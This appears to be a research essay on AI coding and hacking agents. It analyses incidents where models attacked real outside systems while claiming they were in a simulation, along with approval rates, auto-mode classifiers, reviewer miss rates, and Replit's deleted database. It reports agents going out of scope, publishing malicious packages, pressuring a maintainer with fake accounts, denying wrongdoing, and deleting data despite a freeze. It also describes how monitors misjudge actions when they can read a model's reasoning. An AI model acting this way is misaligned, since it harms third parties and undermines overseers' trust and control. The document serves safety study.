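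There is little sign that these models' caution is tied to the tool names and formats of their developers' harnesses. The results don't show whether the models rely on approvals, because Feng and colleagues turned approvals off in all the tests. The two GPT models did slightly worse in Codex, which could be because they had learned to let an approver catch their mistakes there. It could also be because Codex instructs them to keep going or, for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its reasoning effort was lower there.

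Feng and colleagues did not run Claude models in Codex or GPT models in Claude Code because the models would have to continue without their earlier reasoning. Models return a record of their reasoning that the harness must send back at the next step, but Codex discards part of Claude's record and Claude Code discards part of GPT's. In any test of this kind, researchers who overlook this problem could mistake its effects for lost caution.

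*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested agents on setting up projects whose documentation directed them to unsafe software packages. It measured how often they avoided or reported the danger before installing anything. When the documentation named an untrusted package source at a local address, a Claude model caught it in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI, a harness from GitHub. When the untrusted source was an outside website, the model caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI.

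Both differences are too large to be chance, but they point in opposite directions. A model that was generally more careful in its native harness would have done better there in both cases. The harness seems to affect which dangers the model notices rather than how careful it is in general, perhaps through the instructions it gives or the information it shows.

### Changing one feature at a time

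Tests that change a single feature of a harness would show which part matters. Instructions are the easiest part to change. Bagmar and Saraf added a security reminder to their prompt, and on a task involving software versions with known flaws, the agents caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The reminder helped only with the kind of danger it named. In another case, an agent installed a misspelled package without checking it. When asked afterwards whether it had verified the package, it fully described the checks it had skipped, so it had the knowledge but did not use it until prompted.

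None of these studies removed only the approvals from a harness and then counted what the model tried to do. Bagmar and Saraf's comparison is the closest, since they describe Claude Code as asking before it runs a command and Copilot CLI, in their set-up, as running commands immediately. But those harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, and the opposite results for the two package sources make approvals an unlikely explanation.

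*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) compares security settings within each of six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. It measures how well the harness's own protections work, so it is mainly evidence about *q*. It also found that about half of the safeguards it could confirm are off by default, so many agents probably run without them. The closest published test of the model itself is still OpenAI's removal of its confirmation policy, which was a written instruction with no enforcement.

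No study here removed an agent's means of asking the user while leaving the rest of the harness unchanged. Feng and colleagues' scoring would suit such a test because it credits an agent for stopping when there is no authorised way to finish. A tester could run the same tasks in Claude Code with and without the question tool and see whether the model stops, finds a safer route or goes ahead.

Tools are the only safeguard-related feature that researchers have switched off directly. In the chemistry study, they disabled STELLA's external tools and Biomni's tools, then repeated the adaptive attack. With GPT-5.5, the rate of harmful answers went from 54% to 52% for STELLA and from 56% to 60% for Biomni. With GPT-6 Luna, it went from 30% to 28% for STELLA and from 28% to 22% for Biomni. All these rates were still far above the bare models' 2%, so the tools were not the main cause of the increase.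 Disabling STELLA's memory also made little difference. The researchers call these tests exploratory because removing one part of a harness can disrupt the others, and because STELLA kept its code interpreter throughout.

This seems to conflict with Yu's payments experiment, in which models broke the rules only when they had tools. The results probably differ because the harm in the payments system was the transaction itself, which required a tool, while the harm in the chemistry study was a written answer, which the model could give without one. Removing a tool is therefore most informative when the tool itself causes the damage, as a deletion command would with `scans`.

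## Incidents in which models were told of a sandbox that was not closed

Comparisons between harnesses change a model's instructions and tools, but seldom whether the model takes its surroundings to be real. In the blackmail scenario from its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

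These figures don't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The runs were grouped by what the model wrote, not assigned to groups by Anthropic, so something else in its reasoning, such as how seriously it took the threat of shutdown, could have led to both the remark and the blackmail. What a model writes may also differ from what guides its actions, and Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't be sure Claude believed its own statements. A better experiment changes the evidence the model sees and checks whether its actions change. Anthropic ran experiments like that in 2026, after several of its models had attacked real organisations while led to think they were in a simulation.

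### Anthropic's four incidents

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a working sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It disclosed three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

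One outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. Each model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models had their usual safety training, but ran without the filters against hacking that Anthropic applies to its released models.

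| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and, in the worst run, deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
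| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside machines, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet containing other players' targets | Entered one company's systems and downloaded files | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

Anthropic believes that all 15 machines in the Mythos 5 incident belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published the package, removed it within an hour. In its July account, Anthropic rated the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects, because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a working company's data.

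Two of the incidents began when the exercise broke. In one, the research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. In the other, the Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in the harness. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it looked for the flag elsewhere.

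A working way to stop might have prevented much of this. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model always gave up within four turns when restarted from the point where it found its target gone. When it was restarted from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

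### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the models had made an honest mistake. Anthropic had told them there was no internet, and hacking exercises often include realistic detail, so a genuine-looking website was not clear evidence of a real one. This would be like running `rm -rf scans` after reading that the folder is a throwaway copy. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three in that first report, had stopped without prompting.

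By 31 August the company had moved to a mixed explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, but still thought the false statement about internet access had contributed. In September it withdrew the July account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

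Anthropic now describes the two faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when that could cause harm. It still accepts that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed as intended. But it no longer thinks the false description is enough to explain them, after reading the models' written reasoning more thoroughly, running resampling experiments and examining the models' internal activity.

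### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated. To find out whether the evidence justified that, Anthropic showed the run's tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs probably real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the remaining 27%.

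An honest but misinformed model could have produced much of the gap between 79% and 1%. The separate copies saw no context, so they had not read the statement that there was no internet, which gave the model in the run a good reason to distrust appearances. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the model in the run was working on something else.

In replays, Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and edited the latest tool output to make the environment look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model reasoned that it was looking at either the real package registry or a very complete simulation of it, and that it would proceed regardless.

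The model did act differently when the researchers added a line saying plainly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never went on to publish the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, it did so in around 15%. The rate fell to nearly zero after the harness condensed the session into a summary, and was still nearly zero when the model published the package, although evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers presented the question as a private note that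 its operators would not read (27%, against 13% otherwise), a small effect that would not be expected from an honest mistake.

Challenging the model rarely made it stop. At one point it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less and added that the next step was not itself the harmful one. Its first estimate was reason enough to stop under the 1% limit that the earlier illustration gave for acting without safeguards. When challenged in cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

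Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation, the tools detected a signal that the environment was real. The tools can produce fabricated output, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

This evidence counts against the view that Mythos 5 merely assumed it was in a sandbox. A model that did so should become careful once it accepts that it may not be in one, but Mythos 5 accepted this in most replays and continued at the same rate. Its belief still had some effect, since the flat statement stopped the original plan. Perhaps a small remaining doubt was enough for it to continue, in which case it accepted far too much risk on behalf of strangers. Either way, Mythos 5 broke the rule in Anthropic's constitution about taking special care before concluding that a situation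 is unreal.

### Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the website it had found was real, but inferred that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. It questioned this inference in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic's researchers paused the run and asked, it agreed 89% of the time that this was an operating company and claimed 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When they asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

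Anthropic then edited the run in different ways and measured how often the model still acted against the company.

| Change to the run | Any action against the company | Actions that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system denying access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

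Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none, since the model already knew that. The model's behavior is close to the habit of treating whatever is reachable as permitted, which training in tightly closed sandboxes could encourage, although the shared name gave the model another reason to think the company was in scope. In a very similar case, according to Axios in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake in an Irregular exercise and broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional company.

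Of the models in these incidents, the research model came closest to sincerely assuming that it was in a closed sandbox. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was in a sealed replica. Some of its evidence supported this, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. But during the run the model labelled only 31% of the evidence as indicating a real internet, while a separate copy of the model labelled 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

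The model's belief about whether the company was real affected what it did. It backed off in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated. Without either statement, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally stopped. The good outcome that had reassured Anthropic in July was therefore probably lucky, though a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually.

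Even this model tended to find a way to continue its task. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

### How long a scope reminder lasts

Anthropic also tested a plain instruction by restarting Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserting a user message that said only the systems named in the task were in scope and the model should not interact with any others. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the message, and to 40% after three turns. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic examined closely.

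The user's limit stayed in the session in these replays, though a harness can drop it when condensing a long conversation. The model could still read the limit three turns later but usually carried on with what it had been doing, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect. In an unattended run, a user may state a limit many hundreds of turns before it matters. The experiment probably understates how well an early limit works, though, because the researchers inserted the reminder after the model had already gone out of bounds. A limit stated in the first message might have prevented that. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, explicitly ruling out the internet from the start nearly eliminated out-of-scope actions.

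Anthropic now advises the companies that test its models to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the model has to work out what follows from the error, whereas an instruction still applies.

### Internet access on purpose

UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters disabled. In 122 attempts at two hacking exercises over four days, AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of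 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who approves changes. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the model denied wrongdoing when another user flagged the code as malicious. In its reasoning, the model judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, but it still treated the people there as part of the exercise.

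A false statement about internet access can't explain this case, but the set-up resembled Anthropic's incidents in other ways. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the exercises with no apparent solution, and that AISI had not given explicit limits because it hadn't been clear to the institute that models with alignment training needed them. The practice network was also a simulation, so a model had some reason to expect invented characters.

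AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then examined how the model came to act this way. The researchers edited the harness's summary of the session to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tool results, or asked it about its situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

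Anthropic's one-line statement had stopped the original plan every time, so the two results differ a little. The placement of the statements may explain the difference. Anthropic's was in the most recent tool output, while AISI's was in a long summary that contained contradictory statements. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an operator would normally put such an instruction in the system or user prompt, where it might work better.

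The researchers found that Mythos 5's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than weaker Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

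The gap between answers and actions resembles the one Gupta and colleagues found between refusals in chat and tool calls. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about its training to check this. Six of the seven models they tested this way, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others.

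### Newer models in simulated versions

Anthropic and AISI have each built simulated versions of these situations to compare models. Anthropic's hacking exercise has no solution within scope, and an AI auditor simulates the surrounding world and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A second set of tests uses software, data and infrastructure tasks that the model can't complete without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary. AISI's test has 100 hacking scenarios and measures how often a model tries to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

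| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's coding tasks | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly in the hacking exercises, and its successors behaved better. In the coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also behaved badly, trying to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs. The absolute figures are not very reliable. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in about a third of Anthropic's runs but almost never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's. The two tests measure different things, and Anthropic warns that its auditor pushes models towards misbehaviour.

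In Anthropic's hacking exercise, no model caused severe harm while saying that both the systems and the people were real. In the 2025 blackmail test, by contrast, Claude behaved worse when it said the situation was real. One explanation is that a model that suspects the blackmail story is a test will also suspect that it is a test of honesty. A capture-the-flag exercise is openly a test of hacking, so deciding that it is simulated seems to make hacking acceptable.

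Järviniemi and colleagues separate suspicion of a simulation from suspicion of an alignment test because the first may make a model behave worse in a test than in real use, while the second may make it behave better. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's scenarios, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore doesn't confidently attribute their improvement to better alignment.

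Replaying real incidents avoids part of this problem, because most of the recorded evidence is genuine. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the AISI run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Anthropic's replays of its own incidents were mostly encouraging too, though Opus 5 almost never backed off when restarted at the point where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours. These replays start a model partway through another model's misconduct, which it might never have begun itself.

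The incidents involved very few runs, and in all of them somebody had instructed the model to attack a computer system. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The best evidence that a model can push past a sandbox boundary without being told to hack comes from Anthropic's coding tasks, but those tasks were designed to be impossible, and nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible.

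The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode was not in use during these runs. Anthropic estimates that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards also accepted the claim that everything was simulated when it could read the model's reasoning. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

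So far the analysis comes mainly from the two organisations whose tests went wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to staff and transcripts, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR. METR's October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that report, not on an investigation of the incidents.

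### What Anthropic found in its training

Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated. The company suggests that this may bias the models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, and so teach them that their actions have no real consequences.

Anthropic found a rare but direct precedent in Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from tasks on mock websites and applications, and some of the tasks had no working solution. In one case, Mythos 5 had no card of its own to buy a ticket, so it used a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, which was true.

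Training does not seem to have consistently rewarded the claim that nothing was real. In the families of tasks where it occurred, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated incidents, so how often a model makes the claim in training is a poor guide to how it behaves in a test. Anthropic also looked for any biased reasoning and found mild versions in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's episodes. Only 0.5% of those involved that claim. Most commonly, in 42%, the model decided that the tests wouldn't check for something. This suggests a general habit of finding reasons to finish the task more than a specific belief about sandboxes.

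Anthropic did not identify a single cause, but it now believes that leaving a few environments out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. In those environments, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them was also penalised during training for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

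A follow-up experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider set of such environments. The copy initially scored about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. After the further training it scored about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point, scored about 4.1. An AI grader assigned these scores based on 12 simulated scenarios. Older Claude models scored between about 4.5 and 5.9 on the same measure without causing as much harm in the hacking exercise, perhaps because they were less able to carry out an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, the main reason they gave was practical difficulty.

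The experiment changed how much the model practised accepting failure. It did not vary whether the environments were open or closed, or whether Anthropic described them accurately, so it can't show how much of the bias came from learning in sandboxes. It does suggest that a model can learn in simulation to stop at an obstacle. It also suggests that the penalty for unnecessary questions should be tested separately, because a model running unattended needs to be willing to leave a question and stop.

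## What happens in ordinary use when approvals are relaxed

Hacking exercises put models under unusual pressure, but most agents do everyday work for people who gradually stop checking every step. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from their own products on how often users approve, interrupt or stop supervising their agents.

### How people use approval prompts

Claude Code users accept nearly every action the harness asks them about. They accepted 93% in March 2026 (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% by August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic suspects that many people approve actions by reflex, since users reject 39% of the written plans Claude presents. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with than a single command does.

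As of June 2026, 62% of users had either used bypassPermissions mode or told the harness to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Nearly half of users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered every Python script, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

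People also relax their checks as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the model's work from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action.

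Interruptions are a rough measure of that kind of supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow or excessive. Some interruptions probably prevented damage, but the study doesn't show how many. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its questions outnumbered people's interruptions. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for these stops. It labeled 35% as offering a choice between approaches, 12% as requesting missing passwords or access, and 11% as getting approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

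### Harm that people prevented

Suppose an agent has worked at a company for a year without losing a file. That record doesn't show the deletions people refused, the plans they sent back or the runs they stopped halfway. A refusal can also improve the rest of the session, because the harness passes the user's reason to the model. The record therefore depends on both the agent and its supervisors, and could be much worse without the supervisors.

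How much worse relaxed approvals are depends on how well people supervise. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

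If users in general caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, removing their review would let about 16% more through. For the attentive user in the earlier illustration, who catches 19 in 20, removing review would let through 20 times as many.

The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users. They knew someone was evaluating them, but they worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas the owner of `scans` would recognise the folder's name. But the dangerous commands in the study were obvious, and an ordinary user may see a less obvious one with a reassuring description.

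### How auto mode reviews actions

In auto mode, the classifier reviews almost everything except reading and edits inside the project, including shell commands, web requests and tasks the agent hands to another agent. When the mode starts, the harness sets aside the user's broadest permission rules, such as one allowing every Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

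The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and most of the results it received, so the agent can't get an action approved by explaining it, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier. This fits the finding from the Mythos 5 investigation that a monitor flagged far more of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

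The review has two stages. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more actions that should have been blocked. When Anthropic tested the review on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the fast stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases.

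In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the code's history. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person may have stopped some of the nine actions that auto mode would have allowed. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

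When the classifier blocks an action, the harness tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. The model also gets a nudge against asking clarifying questions, but Anthropic does not quote its wording in public documentation, so outsiders can't easily judge how a model would interpret it.

In elliotmilco's *Proceed Without Asking*, a Claude Code user quotes a related instruction he found in the program file after the agent had repeatedly gone off in directions he hadn't approved. According to the instruction, the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, and "for reversible actions that follow from the original request," the model should "proceed without asking." It should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

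This user was watching and had Manual mode on, so the paragraph may have nothing to do with auto mode. He guesses that Anthropic was testing it on some accounts. His case is a single report, but it suggests that an agent may stop asking for approval simply because it is following a false description of its harness.

### Auto-review and what the reviewers miss

OpenAI's Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without review. With Auto-review, a second agent judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent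 continued by a safer route, and after three it stopped to ask the user.

In the running example, Auto-review would not check `rm -rf scans`, because the folder lies inside the area where Codex can write. Claude Code's classifier would check it, because it is a shell command. But Auto-review comes with an operating-system sandbox, whereas a command that Claude Code's classifier wrongly approves may run with the user's full access.

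Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent optimised to finish tasks comes under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They also say OpenAI trains the model to obey policy even in Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no limits. In that mode, the user's protection depends mostly on whether the training worked.

The published miss rates for these reviewers vary widely. Part of the reason is that the tests contain different kinds of danger.

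| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One obviously dangerous command per session | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of agents overstepping | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after strengthening | Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| Auto mode | 128 ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 81% |
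| Auto-review | Invented cases of agents overstepping | 9.7% |

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the stress test that produced the 81% figure. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The other tests of auto mode come from Anthropic or companies it worked with, and most of them contain obviously dangerous actions. The stress test used unclear permissions, which are probably closer to the situations where a well-meaning agent oversteps.

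Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. This test shows more about the models themselves because it included modes with approvals switched off. Across 720 attempts per model, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded in bypassPermissions mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access.

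The Claude models resisted hidden instructions almost as well without the classifier, while Sol's reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and the attacks were developed against an older Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. The result also provides little evidence about overstepping, where no attacker is involved and the agent is trying to help.

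### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic compared harm in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of these sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode.

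This supports Anthropic's claim that the classifier does better than a typical person clicking through prompts. However, users chose their own modes, so there is no proper comparison group. Interviews in Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) show how those choices could distort the result. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, does the same before his agent's comments go to colleagues. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

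Also, a safety system had already flagged these sessions, so the figures don't give the rate of harm in ordinary sessions. They count only harm that got through, so the lower figure for auto mode could come entirely from the classifier's blocks, with the model attempting just as many harmful actions as before. In the terms of the deletion example, the comparison measures *p* × *q*, but the question about disposition concerns *p*.

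Anthropic could get closer to an answer by publishing the same ratings for bypassPermissions and counting what the model attempted in each mode. Even then, the modes might not be comparable, because users who skip all checks may do so mainly in disposable containers, where mistakes do little harm.

False alarms alone could explain why about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial by the classifier. At the measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one denial. Anthropic presents the 10% figure as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", and Kunsman did say that the denials he saw made sense.

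### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was posting publicly about the project he was building with the agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and then told him they could not be restored, but he was able to recover them.

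Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an over-broad sandbox configuration that let the agent write to live production resources during a development task. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the harness enforced it. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

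The agent's excessive access rights made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why it issued the command. It may have misjudged what the command would do, or lost track of the freeze during a long conversation. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had broken his instruction and had panicked. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's account of itself can be unreliable, as Anthropic found when it relied on Claude's statements about its own beliefs.

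The agent may also have carried over habits from training, such as treating every database as disposable or expecting an approver to step in, or it may lack caution in any harness. The case shows that a written freeze can fail, but the reason is unclear without replays of the session that, for example, make it plainer that the database was live.

### Smaller cases from 2026

In 2026, Anthropic published brief descriptions of several entries from its internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

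The agent still had the instruction, but the instruction was vague, and the agent's access let it delete shared work. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, in which the model understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user intended. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes about what an action will affect, although a user who has lost work would find it hard to tell which had happened.

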